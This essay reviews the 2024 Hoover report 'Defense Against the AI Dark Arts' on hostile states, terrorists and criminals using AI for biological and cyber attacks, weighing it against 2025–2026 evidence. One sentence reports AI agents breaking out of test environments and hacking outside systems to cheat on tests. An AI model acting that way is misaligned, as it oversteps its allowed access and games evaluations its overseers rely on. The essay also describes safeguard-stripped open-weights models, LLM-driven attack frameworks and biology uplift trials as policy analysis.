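# Philip Zelikow on hostile states, terrorists and criminals using AI for biological and cyber attacks

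## Who Philip Zelikow is and what his AI report argues

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), by Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, centrally argues that governments should prepare now for the harm that "the worst people in the world" could do with the most capable AI. Its lead author, Philip Zelikow, is an American historian and former diplomat, and the report comes from the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford University. He and his three co-authors think that "AI safety" has come to mean little more than checking the products of private companies. They don't object to this checking, but an enemy could use other AI tools, or use those products in ways their makers didn't intend. The danger they put first is that America and its friends could become vulnerable to "world-changing surprise" from powerful enemies with their own AI tools.

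This is usually called strategic surprise, meaning an enemy capability that defenders did not foresee and that changes the balance of power. The AI in question is frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. A frontier model can be an ordinary one two years later.

### The historian and his co-authors

Zelikow was a historian and government official before he turned to AI. He held a chair in history at the University of Virginia for twenty-five years and worked in five administrations, from Reagan's through Obama's, before consulting for Biden's, according to the Hoover Institution. He worked on the diplomacy to unify Germany and end the Cold War as a member of the National Security Council staff from 1989 to 1991, and was counselor of the State Department from 2005 to 2007, according to the Aspen Security Forum's profile *Philip Zelikow*. Presidents of both parties appointed him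 to their Intelligence Advisory Board, where he served from 2001 to 2003 and from 2011 to 2013, according to his CV, the University of Virginia's *Philip Zelikow* (2024).

He has also directed three bipartisan commissions: one on federal election reform in 2001, the 9/11 Commission, and most recently the Covid Crisis Group, whose report, *Lessons from the Covid War*, the American Academy in Berlin dates to April 2023. The last two examined disasters that had caught the American government unready, and the AI report can be read as an attempt to do a commission's work before the disaster. This is an inference, since the four authors never mention September 11 and mention Covid only in passing, chiefly to say that the United States, in spite of it, "remains poorly prepared against biological dangers."

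The report came more directly from the Workshops on Urgent Security Choices, a program that Zelikow leads at Hoover and that began in 2024. According to the Hoover Institution, participants look for strategic choices that may arise within one or two years, rather than doing long-term research, and try to work out both what a government should choose and how it would carry out that choice. Zelikow was arguing at the time that a period of maximum danger might be close, with a serious possibility of worldwide war. The program's list of near-term choices included a security agenda for AI, along with the energy transition and the reform of allied defenses. This background explains much of the tone of the AI report, in which 2025 repeatedly appears as the time to start.

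Three people wrote the report with Zelikow. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace from 2021 to 2026 and sat on the board of Inflection AI when the report came out. Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and later founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American strength in AI and other technologies. Jason Matheny was then president of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, and had earlier directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies.

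Some of the report's ideas were discussed as early as July 2024 at a conference of the Aspen Strategy Group, whose *Intelligent Defense* (2024) collects papers from that year's workshop on AI and national security. Carnegie and RAND sponsored other meetings. The authors showed drafts to officials in several governments and to leading AI companies, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs an international scientific panel on AI safety, read more than one version. The authors are insiders writing for people who can act on the report, which shows in their confidence that governments and AI companies can work as partners and in how much space they give to contracts, electricity and building permits.

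The report has fewer than thirty pages, in five parts. In the first, the authors set out the missions of a joint defensive effort:

- threat evaluation, which is government work to find out what the worst actors could do with advanced AI;
- countermeasures, the specific means of defeating a known threat, such as a vaccine or a software patch;
- preparedness, the standing capacity that helps a society withstand many kinds of attack or outbreak;
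- coping with uncertainty about where the technology is going.

They then discuss the scope of the work, the allies who should share in it, the partnership with private companies, and finally AI models that anyone can download. The paper contains little about weapons, with only a few sentences each on biology and cyberspace. Most of the rest is about the institutions that would have to study these dangers.

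### Three agendas, one of them set aside

Zelikow described the report's scope most clearly in an interview with the Hoover Institution shortly after the report appeared. The interview is probably the one listed as *AI In A Year Of Living Dangerously*, dated January 22, 2025. In it, he sorted the national security agenda for AI into three "buckets."

The first agenda covers military uses of AI, such as picking out targets or deciding what rules should bind autonomous weapons. Zelikow called it interesting but set it aside because many people already work on it. The four authors do the same on the first page of the report.

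The second bucket is the safety of private products such as large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. This is ordinarily a matter of consumer protection, but Zelikow said it becomes a matter of national security when a product could enable something that "might kill thousands of people." He expected models that clearly present such risks within a couple of years. In 2024 this job belonged to the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangers. Britain and the United States had set up the first ones little more than a year before, and both had begun testing new models from three leading companies before release. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of such institutes.

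The third bucket is what adversaries could do with frontier AI, and Zelikow named China as one. He pointed out that the companies are not trying to hurt the United States, but an adversary might be, and might design a model for that purpose and train it on data that no company uses, such as satellite telemetry. A safety institute would never see that model, even if it tested every commercial product perfectly.

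The authors describe two overlaps between the second and third buckets. First, evaluators in both cases have to push an advanced model toward harmful behavior to learn what it can do. Second, only a handful of companies can build frontier models, so governments need their help whether they are checking a product or imagining an enemy's weapon. Otherwise, the two jobs are separate. Companies have no commercial reason to study what a hostile intelligence service might build, and they lack the classified information to do it well.

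An altered open-weights model is a harder case that lies between the two. The trained parameters of an open-weights model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public, so anyone can run it and alter it. The authors take it as obvious that bad actors will strip the safeguards from such a model and retrain it on malicious data. They do not settle whether the result is still a misused product or has become the enemy's own design, and perhaps nobody can draw the line exactly. Still, the two ends of the range are clear enough to name. *Product misuse* is harm done with a model that a company built for ordinary purposes. *Adversary-designed AI* is a model that a hostile state or group builds or trains for its own harmful ends. The report is novel mostly for the attention the authors pay to adversary-designed AI.

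### Hostile use and loss of control

The buckets are Zelikow's own. In the report, the four authors instead divide the subject into two kinds of threat that the US government should be formally responsible for evaluating. The first is what the worst people and governments could do with the most advanced possible models, including biological and cyber attacks and other forms of strategic surprise. The second is loss of control of a highly capable *misaligned* model, meaning one that pursues ends its makers did not intend, which could cause harm even if nobody wanted it.

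Hostile use covers all of Zelikow's third bucket and the catastrophic end of his second. Loss of control has no bucket of its own. In the interview, he said that some people think rogue AI is a very serious danger and others do not, and that his group did not know who was right, so government had better find out. The authors give loss of control one bullet point in the report and little attention afterwards. Attacks by hostile states, terrorists and criminals are all hostile use, which is the focus from here on.

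### Planning without a forecast

The authors take "no position about the imminence of, or dangers posed by" artificial general intelligence (AGI), though they take the prospect seriously. They use the term for systems that reach or begin to exceed the upper limits of human ability in all or most kinds of thinking, and that may speed up the development of even more capable AI. But they also think that some breakthroughs may have little to do with AGI or language models and may come from AI adapted to some highly specialized task, so a plan that waits for AGI would miss them.

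So they look for something worth doing under any forecast. Using a mountaineering metaphor, they say governments should build a "base camp," a capacity to evaluate the worst dangers and prompt the necessary countermeasures. They leave open whether governments should also push for the AGI "summit," or push companies toward it. Their neutrality has limits, though. Elsewhere in the report they say that AI systems meaningfully improving themselves, and so speeding up work toward AGI, "could happen in 2025." The neutrality also doesn't bind each author individually. By March 2025 Schmidt had co-written a separate paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is not evidence of Zelikow's views. One of Schmidt's co-authors on that paper, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, discussed it on a podcast with Frazier and Patja, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*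 (2025).

The authors give a historical reason for not forecasting, drawn from Nathan Rosenberg's 1996 essay "Uncertainty and Technological Change." Their first example is the computer, which the people and companies who built the early machines thought would have very limited uses. Rosenberg called it "a mistaken conceit" to laugh at them now. He argued that new technologies arrive "in a very primitive condition" and that their later uses depend on a long process of improvement that has not yet happened. The inventor knows the primitive version better than anyone, but that is little help in guessing what the improved one will be for. The authors add that inventions also bring surprises when they combine across fields. Lasers and glass fibers together transformed communications, and biotechnology grew out of the discovery of DNA and, much later, cheap digital processing of genetic data.

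They conclude from this that governments cannot simply ask the companies what is coming, since the pioneers have often been the most surprised. Governments need an independent way to find out, and they should start by experimenting much more with the uses and misuses of existing models. In the interview, Zelikow compared the situation to the discovery of nuclear fission. He said nobody tried to ban work on fission, so the American government had a grave responsibility to stay at the front of the research. He thinks a ban on AI research would probably be futile too, and he and his co-authors did not ask for one.

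The history is persuasive, but it supports only part of the report. If predictions about new technologies usually fail, as Zelikow says, then predictions of catastrophe also deserve some suspicion, and the stories of the computer and the optical fiber are mainly about unexpected benefits. Rosenberg gives governments a reason to pay people to investigate, but no reason to expect that those people will find a new pathogen or a new way into a power grid. The authors need evidence about biology and cyberspace to support that expectation.

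### A picture from December 2024

Zelikow and colleagues published the report on December 4, 2024, between Donald Trump's election and his return to office, and wrote it partly for the incoming administration. They argued that the American lead in AI was smaller than most Americans believed, citing Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese company Tencent that had outperformed Meta's open-weights Llama 3.1 on a broad range of tests. They also mentioned two other Chinese models, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek R1, and OpenAI's o1. All of these models are now far behind the frontier.

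Zelikow's statements on AI date from the same period, 2024 and early 2025. The Hoover Institution released a short video of him on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that August, and the interview followed the report within weeks. He acknowledged that such views might soon be outdated, and he did not claim to know what the technology would look like "in even one year or two."

By 2026 the alarm had spread beyond Zelikow's circle. In May, advisers who had guided AI policy under presidents of different parties wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026) that AI posed "immediate risks to national security" and that the country lacked a strong plan. In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest frontier models on security grounds, according to Ferren in *The U.S. Is Losing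 the AI Credibility War to Itself*. That measure is hard to reconcile with a defense that Zelikow and his co-authors wanted allies to share from the start. Loss of control, which they covered only in a bullet point, is no longer just theoretical. In September the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* described reports, all from the preceding ten weeks, of AI agents that broke out of their test environments and hacked outside systems to cheat on the tests.

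## Which attackers they fear, and what AI would give them

Evaluators can get access to a company's model and look for harmful uses before a criminal finds them, but they can't test AI designed by an adversary, who has strong reasons to hide it.

The training data could make the hidden model very different from anything on the market. Zelikow and colleagues list military, law enforcement, proprietary, criminal and behavioral data, as well as telemetry, the readings that sensors send automatically. Technology companies already hold plenty of behavioral data, but no AI company has a foreign army's records, and an evaluator who has seen only commercial models can't know what a similar model would do after training on them. Zelikow and colleagues don't say either, and they give no example of such a model in use.

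They also question the common assumption that only a few frontier companies can produce dangerous AI. Someone may eventually train a much narrower model for a single dangerous use. If so, adversary-designed AI could come from groups that could never afford to compete with OpenAI or Google.

### China, and a few words about everyone else

The report focuses mostly on hostile states, and China is the only rival the authors name. They think skill in AI is already widespread and that a lack of computing power may be what holds a country back. They think China can make up for some of its shortage through its network organization, its access to energy, and its access to data without legal constraints such as copyright. They also say the Chinese military was already using Llama 3, an open-weights model from Meta. They do not describe a biological or cyber attack that China might carry out or explain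 why it would want to.

The word "terrorist" does not appear in the report. "Nonstate actors" appears twice, once for groups that might train their own models and once for groups that might attack data centers. Zelikow went slightly further on his own in the Hoover Institution interview. In his comparison with nuclear fission, he raised the risk that others, "maybe even nonstate actors," could use such a discovery to kill millions before anyone noticed the danger. He did not name a group or explain how such a group would find the staff or the computing power.

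The authors' only prediction about criminals is that "transnational criminal networks", like governments, will probably obtain some of the AI capabilities they want, whatever restrictions are in place. That is plausible, but the authors don't say which capabilities or what the criminals would do with them, and they don't mention fraud or ransomware, the obvious candidates.

These gaps matter because the three kinds of attacker would gain different things from AI. The ability to do harm that AI adds is usually called *uplift*. A chatbot that teaches basic laboratory technique might help a small group of amateurs a great deal but hardly help a state with its own virologists. A general warning about "the worst people in the world" leaves out this difference, so the claims about cyberattacks and biology need checking separately for each kind of attacker.

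### More productive hackers

The authors make their claim about cyberattacks in one sentence, writing that AI could worsen the dangers that today come only from "the most skilled or well-resourced hackers" by making less-skilled attackers more productive. They are predicting both that weaker hackers will get more done and that they will be able to do what only the best could do before. Events in late 2026 support the first prediction much better than the second.

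Much of the evidence concerns Artex, an open-source penetration-testing tool that uses a large language model to run a cyberattack, from scouting the target to copying its data. Organizations use such tools to find weaknesses in their own systems by attacking them. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces an alert about Artex that the FBI issued in November. According to the alert, people with "minimal technical expertise" can use Artex to run complex operations against many targets at once, and some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Attackers seeking money took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another campaign hit customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service and led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts.

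The FBI traces these campaigns back only to August, so they have done a lot of damage in a few months. But the alert does not show that novices carried them out, and nobody knows how well the same attackers would have done without Artex.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a similar pattern on November 24 in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post by three of its staff on "agentic offensive frameworks," meaning Artex and programs like it. Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its staff found that attackers with these tools work faster than those without them, search more exhaustively, learn at once from failed attempts and spend little. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. The staff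 also wrote that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability.

So the British evidence mostly concerns scale. It fits the forecast in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the agency's annual review, that AI will very likely make hostile actors faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals. The evidence is also very recent. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that when the agency launched the review on November 3, officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

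The best support for the stronger prediction is in the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning issued on December 5. The bureau describes AI-driven attacks that rapidly chain together several minor configuration errors until the attacker has administrative control. Combining small errors into a full break-in has usually taken an experienced hacker, so some elite ability seems to be spreading to less skilled attackers. The "super intelligence" in the title refers only to the AI of 2026. A Trump administration executive order directs the bureau to use the term, as Skinner explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

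The FBI did not say who was responsible. American officials told the New York Times that they suspect hackers tied to China of using Artex to breach several US agencies, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Beijing routinely denies such accusations. If the officials are right, the rival that worries Zelikow most attacked the American government with a program anyone could download. That would be much closer to product misuse than to AI designed by an adversary.

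Investigators have not publicly identified an enemy-designed model in any of these incidents. This is weak evidence that no such models exist, because a competent intelligence service would keep them secret and the public record contains only attacks that somebody noticed. But the most novel part of the report remains untested, while the more familiar worry about misuse has come true.

Zelikow also said in the interview, without elaborating, that the dangers in cryptography could be "game changing." AsiaOne reports that on December 2, 2026 the US National Security Agency said unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. This is close to the kind of surprise he had in mind, except that companies made the discoveries and the government heard about them.

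### New biology and untrained hands

Zelikow and his coauthors expect biological risks to escalate as AI models become linked to further advances in biotechnology, in a country still unprepared after Covid. They again give the point only one sentence, but Zelikow expanded on it in the Hoover Institution interview. He said the AI scientists who had just won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry had shown that AI can help create new kinds of molecules and "actually invent new biology." This could create unique dangers, he said, when the world's biodefenses are "pretty tattered."

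His account of the prize mixes up two achievements. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind won half of it for predicting the shapes of proteins with AI, and David Baker won the other half for designing new proteins. The worry doesn't depend on who did what, because if researchers can design useful proteins on a computer, someone else might design harmful ones.

A different danger, described elsewhere in the report, is that someone could retrain an open-weights model on virology publications to make it a better "digital tutor" for a would-be weapon maker. A design tool mainly helps people who already have a laboratory and know how to use it, while a tutor helps novices. Most public experiments have tested AI as a tutor.

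*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which filter dangerous requests, were switched off.

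All participants had the same five tasks, which model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence: handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The researchers stated the goal of each task but gave no method, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Very few people got through the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 with AI managed it (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference of one person tells us almost nothing. The other results lean toward a modest benefit:

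| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The only statistically significant difference in the table was the one among regular attenders. The group with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI makes success less likely.

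The models' mistakes explain part of this. They gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA work they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it grew more convinced it would have helped them.

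Hong and colleagues therefore give good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn untrained individuals into capable virologists in eight weeks, which counts against the more alarming stories about lone amateurs. The evidence is much weaker for late-2026 models, since a better model could avoid errors such as wrong DNA sequences. It is weaker still for a group that includes one trained biologist, who might catch those errors anyway.

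Results from computer-based tasks look more worrying. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, covers a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that the need for hands-on skill still gives us some protection, though differences in the models and tasks may explain part of the gap. According to the review, people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers, while specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. If that is right, trials with beginners may miss the people who would gain the most.

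A newer trial adds little evidence. The developers of an AI model called Beam had novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but it also reported a small sample, a large outlier and no statistically significant result. Comparing two models also doesn't show how much either one helps compared with having no AI. The participants only wrote plans, so the trial did not test laboratory work.

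None of these studies tests the danger that Zelikow described in the interview. A state weapons program already has trained staff and laboratories, so the question is whether AI would let it design something its scientists could not have made before. A trial with novices can't answer that, however large it is. His claim about states and biological weapons remains a reasonable worry, but there has been no public test of it.

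### Why they would hold back open weights

Zelikow and his colleagues make their most detailed argument about attackers when they discuss open-weights models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, had advised the government to keep watching and not yet favor either openness or restriction. Zelikow and his colleagues instead want a presumption against releasing the weights of frontier models unless an independent evaluator has assessed the risks first. They are not proposing a ban, since a model could pass the evaluation.

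Their reasons are mostly about losing control of a model once people can download it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, and large platforms publish what they learn about attackers. Nobody can watch a downloaded copy in the same way. Users can remove its guardrails and retrain it on malicious data, and the company cannot recall the model if someone later finds a new danger. Zelikow and his co-authors therefore want pre-release tests to include versions without guardrails and versions retrained on data an adversary might use.

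They also worry that users will make a released model far more capable than it was when evaluators tested it. They call this "capability overhang" and cite OpenAI's o1 as proof. The example shows that further training can add a great deal to a model, but not that outsiders with a downloaded copy could do as well, because OpenAI made the improvements itself and never published o1's weights.

The authors then separate direct threats from indirect ones. The direct threat is misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. As an example, they cite altered copies of Llama 2 that criminals were already offering on the dark web for writing malicious code. The indirect threat, which they think has received less attention, is that an open model saves a rival state time and money in building its own advanced systems, helping it get around American export controls. This also connects the two categories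 of attack, since an adversary can use a model that an American company gives away to build its own AI.

Artex is an attack program, not a model, but it supports their point about recall. Its developer took down the original copy in October 2026, after reports of malicious use. Altered versions, archived copies and a commercial edition kept circulating, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control consoles exposed on the internet, according to the FBI alert in JC Post.

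The British findings give the authors more mixed support. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the new attacks largely to attack frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers," as Martin quotes it. An API is the connection through which customers use a model that stays on the company's computers. So attackers use open models, but they also buy illicit access to models whose weights are private. With private models, the company at least has a chance to notice the attackers and cut them off.

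A presumption that binds only American companies has a more basic weakness. Zelikow and his co-authors open their report by warning that the best open-weights model might already be Chinese. If so, holding back a comparable American model would deny China little, and criminals could use the Chinese one. The presumption makes most sense for a model clearly ahead of everything public, or as a rule that several countries adopt together. Zelikow and his co-authors do say that some international alignment may be vital.

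The authors concede that adversaries could also get around the restrictions by stealing the weights of closed models if companies do not secure them well enough, and they say the threat needs more study. In December 2026, according to AsiaOne, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were still vulnerable to sophisticated attacks by state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that the assessments came from RAND, which had no access to its systems. The authors accept that their restrictions would "mitigate proliferation, not prevent it," and conclude that if dangerous abilities spread anyway, governments will need threat evaluation and countermeasures even more.

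## Whether defense can keep up with attack

Threat evaluation helps only if defenders can do something about the dangers they find. The *offense–defense balance* is how hard and expensive attacking is compared with preventing or limiting the damage. A cheap drone that can destroy an expensive tank shifts the balance toward the attacker, and a cheap way to jam drones shifts it back toward the defender.

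Zelikow and colleagues do not measure the balance between attack and defense or say which side AI will favor. They could hardly do so while holding that nobody knows what the dangers will look like. But their plan depends on that balance, because a government that spends heavily on finding out what its enemies could do is betting that it will then find a way to counter those threats in time.

### The argument in steps

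The authors make their case in pieces across the report. It runs roughly like this:

1. Dangerous AI capabilities will spread to hostile governments and to some criminal networks.
2. Restrictions can slow that spread but not stop it.
3. Nobody can predict what form the worst capabilities will take.
4. Defenders can counter only the dangers they have already explored.
5. So governments must build and study dangerous models before enemies use them.

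The attacks of late 2026 make it hard to dispute that dangerous tools spread and that withdrawing them does little good. Unpredictability is harder to deal with, because evaluators may spend years studying the wrong danger. Zelikow and his co-authors propose searching widely, by having the most advanced models explore whatever an enemy could train or manipulate them to do. That might at least reveal dangers no analyst had thought of.

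The fourth step, as written here, is also stronger than the authors' wording. They say that people who study a threat are "usually those most expert" in what would counter it, and that building harmful models "may be the best way" to prevent the harm. Many defenses don't require that knowledge. A company that updates its software and deletes forgotten keys is harder to attack, whatever program the attacker uses. Under the authors' weaker wording, governments should build a dangerous model when they expect to learn something from it that ordinary security wouldn't cover. That policy is sensible, but somebody has to decide which models qualify.

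### The vaccine analogy

The authors use an analogy from medicine to support the idea of exploring first. Scientists who design vaccines work with dangerous pathogens, and sometimes develop them, in costly laboratories at the two highest levels of biological containment. The authors think AI may be similar, and that countermeasures will probably involve advanced AI themselves. Zelikow put it more strongly in the Hoover Institution interview, saying that scientists "have to develop the virus" to make a vaccine for it.

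Part of the comparison with virus research holds up well. Defenders need something to test a defense on, so a team that wants to know what a model could do after training on military telemetry may have to train one, much as a virologist needs a virus to study. In both fields, the people who understand the danger are likely to be the ones who can suggest a remedy, and the work needs strict containment.

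But Zelikow overstates what vaccines require. *Lessons from the Covid War* (2023), by his own Covid Crisis Group, recounts that genetic sequences from China "kick-started early work on vaccines" while Chinese authorities were withholding samples of the virus. Researchers elsewhere needed samples for diagnostic tests but could start on vaccines without them. Similarly, defenders against AI may sometimes be able to study a method of attack without building a model that carries it out.

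Another difficulty is that a hostile government's model, trained on data that nobody else has, might have little in common with the copy that defenders built. By contrast, a virus is much the same when it spreads from one country to the next, so a vaccine that works against a sample should work against the outbreak. The defenders' best hope is that different models lead to the same attacks, through the same software flaw or with the same pathogen, because a defense against the attack would then work whichever model produced it.

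The analogy is weakest on delivery. A software company can sometimes write a patch and send it to every customer within hours. A vaccine has to be developed, tested for safety and manufactured, and then health workers have to give it to millions of people while the disease spreads. Defenders who use AI to discover that an enemy could make a certain virus can start this work earlier, but they will still need the vaccine.

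### Matheny's cost comparison

Jason Matheny, who wrote the report with Zelikow and two others, compared the costs of biological attack and defense at the Aspen Strategy Group's 2024 meeting. According to a column in the Deccan Herald by a member of the group, he concluded that someone might now use AI to develop a virus capable of killing millions for less than $100,000, while developing a new vaccine or antiviral against it could cost billions. He added that a pathogen able to kill hundreds of millions would cost no more to create than one able to kill hundreds of thousands. These figures do not appear in the report, and the column does not show how Matheny calculated them.

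If Matheny's figure of $100,000 for the virus is right, even a $1 billion vaccine would cost ten thousand times what the attacker spent. If the virus instead cost $10 million, a hundred times his figure, the vaccine would still cost a hundred times as much as the virus.

It is less clear that AI is the reason the attack is cheap. The same column mentions a research team that created horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in six months for $100,000 some years ago. Experts could already make a virus at Matheny's price, so AI's main effect would have to be letting less expert people do it. That depends on skill, which his figure doesn't include, and hardly any of the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial completed the core tasks with AI's help.

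The $100,000 also buys only a virus, and the attacker can't be sure that it works. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, an October 2025 paper by Cross and Carus, quotes Cambridge researchers who call the move from design to physical testing "a significant pinch point." The attacker must then spread the agent. A contagious virus spreads largely on its own, but other agents need dispersal equipment, and Cross and Carus know of only two countries, the Soviet Union and the United States, that developed such equipment on a large scale.

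*Biosecurity 2026* (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study that found 33 biological terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2019, which killed nine people in all. The column's example of a terrorist group is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, which is a chemical weapon rather than a biological one. Matheny thinks such a group could do "orders of magnitude more damage" today. The small number of past deaths doesn't refute him, because it is weak evidence about a rare catastrophe that new technology makes possible.

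Matheny's comparison also leaves out the defenses that already exist. Governments hold stocks of smallpox vaccine, for example, which would help against smallpox but not a new virus. More importantly, a country comes out ahead if it spends less on defense than the damage it prevents, even if it spends more than its attacker, and a few billion dollars is very little beside the cost of a pandemic. So the comparison explains how a small group could threaten a rich country, but not why the country couldn't afford a defense, which is limited more by time than by money.

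### Where attackers have the advantage

Three months after the report, Schmidt took a position on the balance between attack and defense that his earlier co-authors had avoided. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that attackers have the advantage in biology and in critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. In biology, developing a cure takes longer than creating and releasing a pathogen, which multiplies in the meantime. Many viruses still have no cure.

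The problem in infrastructure is "patch lag," the delay before an operator installs a fix, which can last years or decades. Some systems must run without interruption. Others depend on software whose maker has gone out of business, or on equipment that works only with an old version. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, more resilient.

A fast patch may protect a browser the same day but leave a water plant exposed for ten years. Delays in installing patches come from budgets and habits as much as from technology. A utility that replaced its old control software would be better defended without any new AI, but there is no fix that simple for biological attacks.

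The historian Niall Ferguson, a fellow at Hoover like Zelikow, thinks that advances in frontier AI favor cyber attackers in the short run, though the advantage may later return to defenders. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, relies mainly on the case of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls. An attacker needs only one such flaw, while defenders have to find and fix them all.

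Anthropic gave more than 50 large organizations access to its Mythos model under a program called Project Glasswing, with $100 million in credits to use it. This is the closest anyone has come so far to trying what Zelikow and his co-authors recommend, which is to explore a danger early and give defenders a head start. But the head start came from a company rather than a government, and it was short, since Anthropic expected others to match the model within six to 18 months.

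The two papers that Schmidt signed lead to different policies. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread widely where it favors defense, and restrict it where it favors attack and could cause a catastrophe. They rely on deterring rival states and on keeping AI chips and model weights away from terrorists. Zelikow and his co-authors rely much more on countermeasures. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about biology, countermeasures are least reliable in the field where failure could kill the most people. Governments would then need restrictions as well, even imperfect ones, because delay gives vaccine makers more time.

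### Whether states want biological weapons

A capability becomes a threat only when somebody wants to use it. Cross and Carus doubt that advances in biotechnology lead states to start weapons programs. By their count, only about two dozen countries have had organized biological weapons programs since 1900, and never more than ten had them at the same time. Most programs employed fewer than 100 people and never had an effective weapon. Only Japan used biological weapons on a large scale, against China in the Second World War.

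Cross and Carus think the main reason is that these weapons have little military use. International disapproval helps, but states can easily give up weapons they don't value. Covid probably made contagious weapons even less attractive, because it showed that nobody can control where a pandemic spreads. They call AI's effect on the threat, particularly from people with little or moderate skill, "untested and unproven."

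This argument works well against anyone who treats a new technology as evidence of a new weapons program. It is weaker against Zelikow and his co-authors, who ask what the worst actors could do, a question that matters even if there are only a few of them. Cross and Carus themselves report the US government's view that Russia and North Korea have offensive programs. They also describe how intelligence agencies have badly misjudged such programs, overestimating Germany's in the Second World War and grossly underestimating the Soviet Union's near the end of the Cold War. Given that record, a government has some reason to find out for itself what is possible.

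Past biological weapons had little value, but that may not last either. Only months earlier, Cross had co-written a more worrying assessment. *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?* (Mauroni and Cross, 2025) argues that new biotechnology has "transformed the threat." As Graham and colleagues summarize it, China could turn its civilian research toward more tailored weapons if its leaders chose to, although open sources don't prove that it has an offensive program today. The two papers are compatible, since the earlier one concerns what one state could do and the later one concerns what makes states start programs. But a weapon that an attacker could aim and control would remove much of the reason states have lost interest.

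There is no similar doubt about intent in cyberspace, where hostile states and criminals already attack all the time.

### Making the danger in order to study it

The conclusion is the hardest part of the argument to accept. Zelikow and colleagues expect much of the work to require AI models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm," which they call "a fraught, humbling, and morally challenging necessity." The obvious objection is that someone could steal such a model, or a careless employee or failed safeguard could let it out, and the government would then have created the danger it set out to prevent.

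Virologists had this dispute first. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that in early 2012, US officials gave the virologist Michael Imperiale drafts of two papers about altering a lethal bird flu so it might spread among people. A foreign government thought one draft too risky to mail or email. The officials who had funded the research considered it vital preparation for a pandemic, while some scientists wondered whether the work could cause one.

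American policy has since moved toward the critics' position. Graham and colleagues record that in May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research by foreign organizations in countries of concern or where oversight is inadequate. Such research makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The order doesn't rule out all of it.

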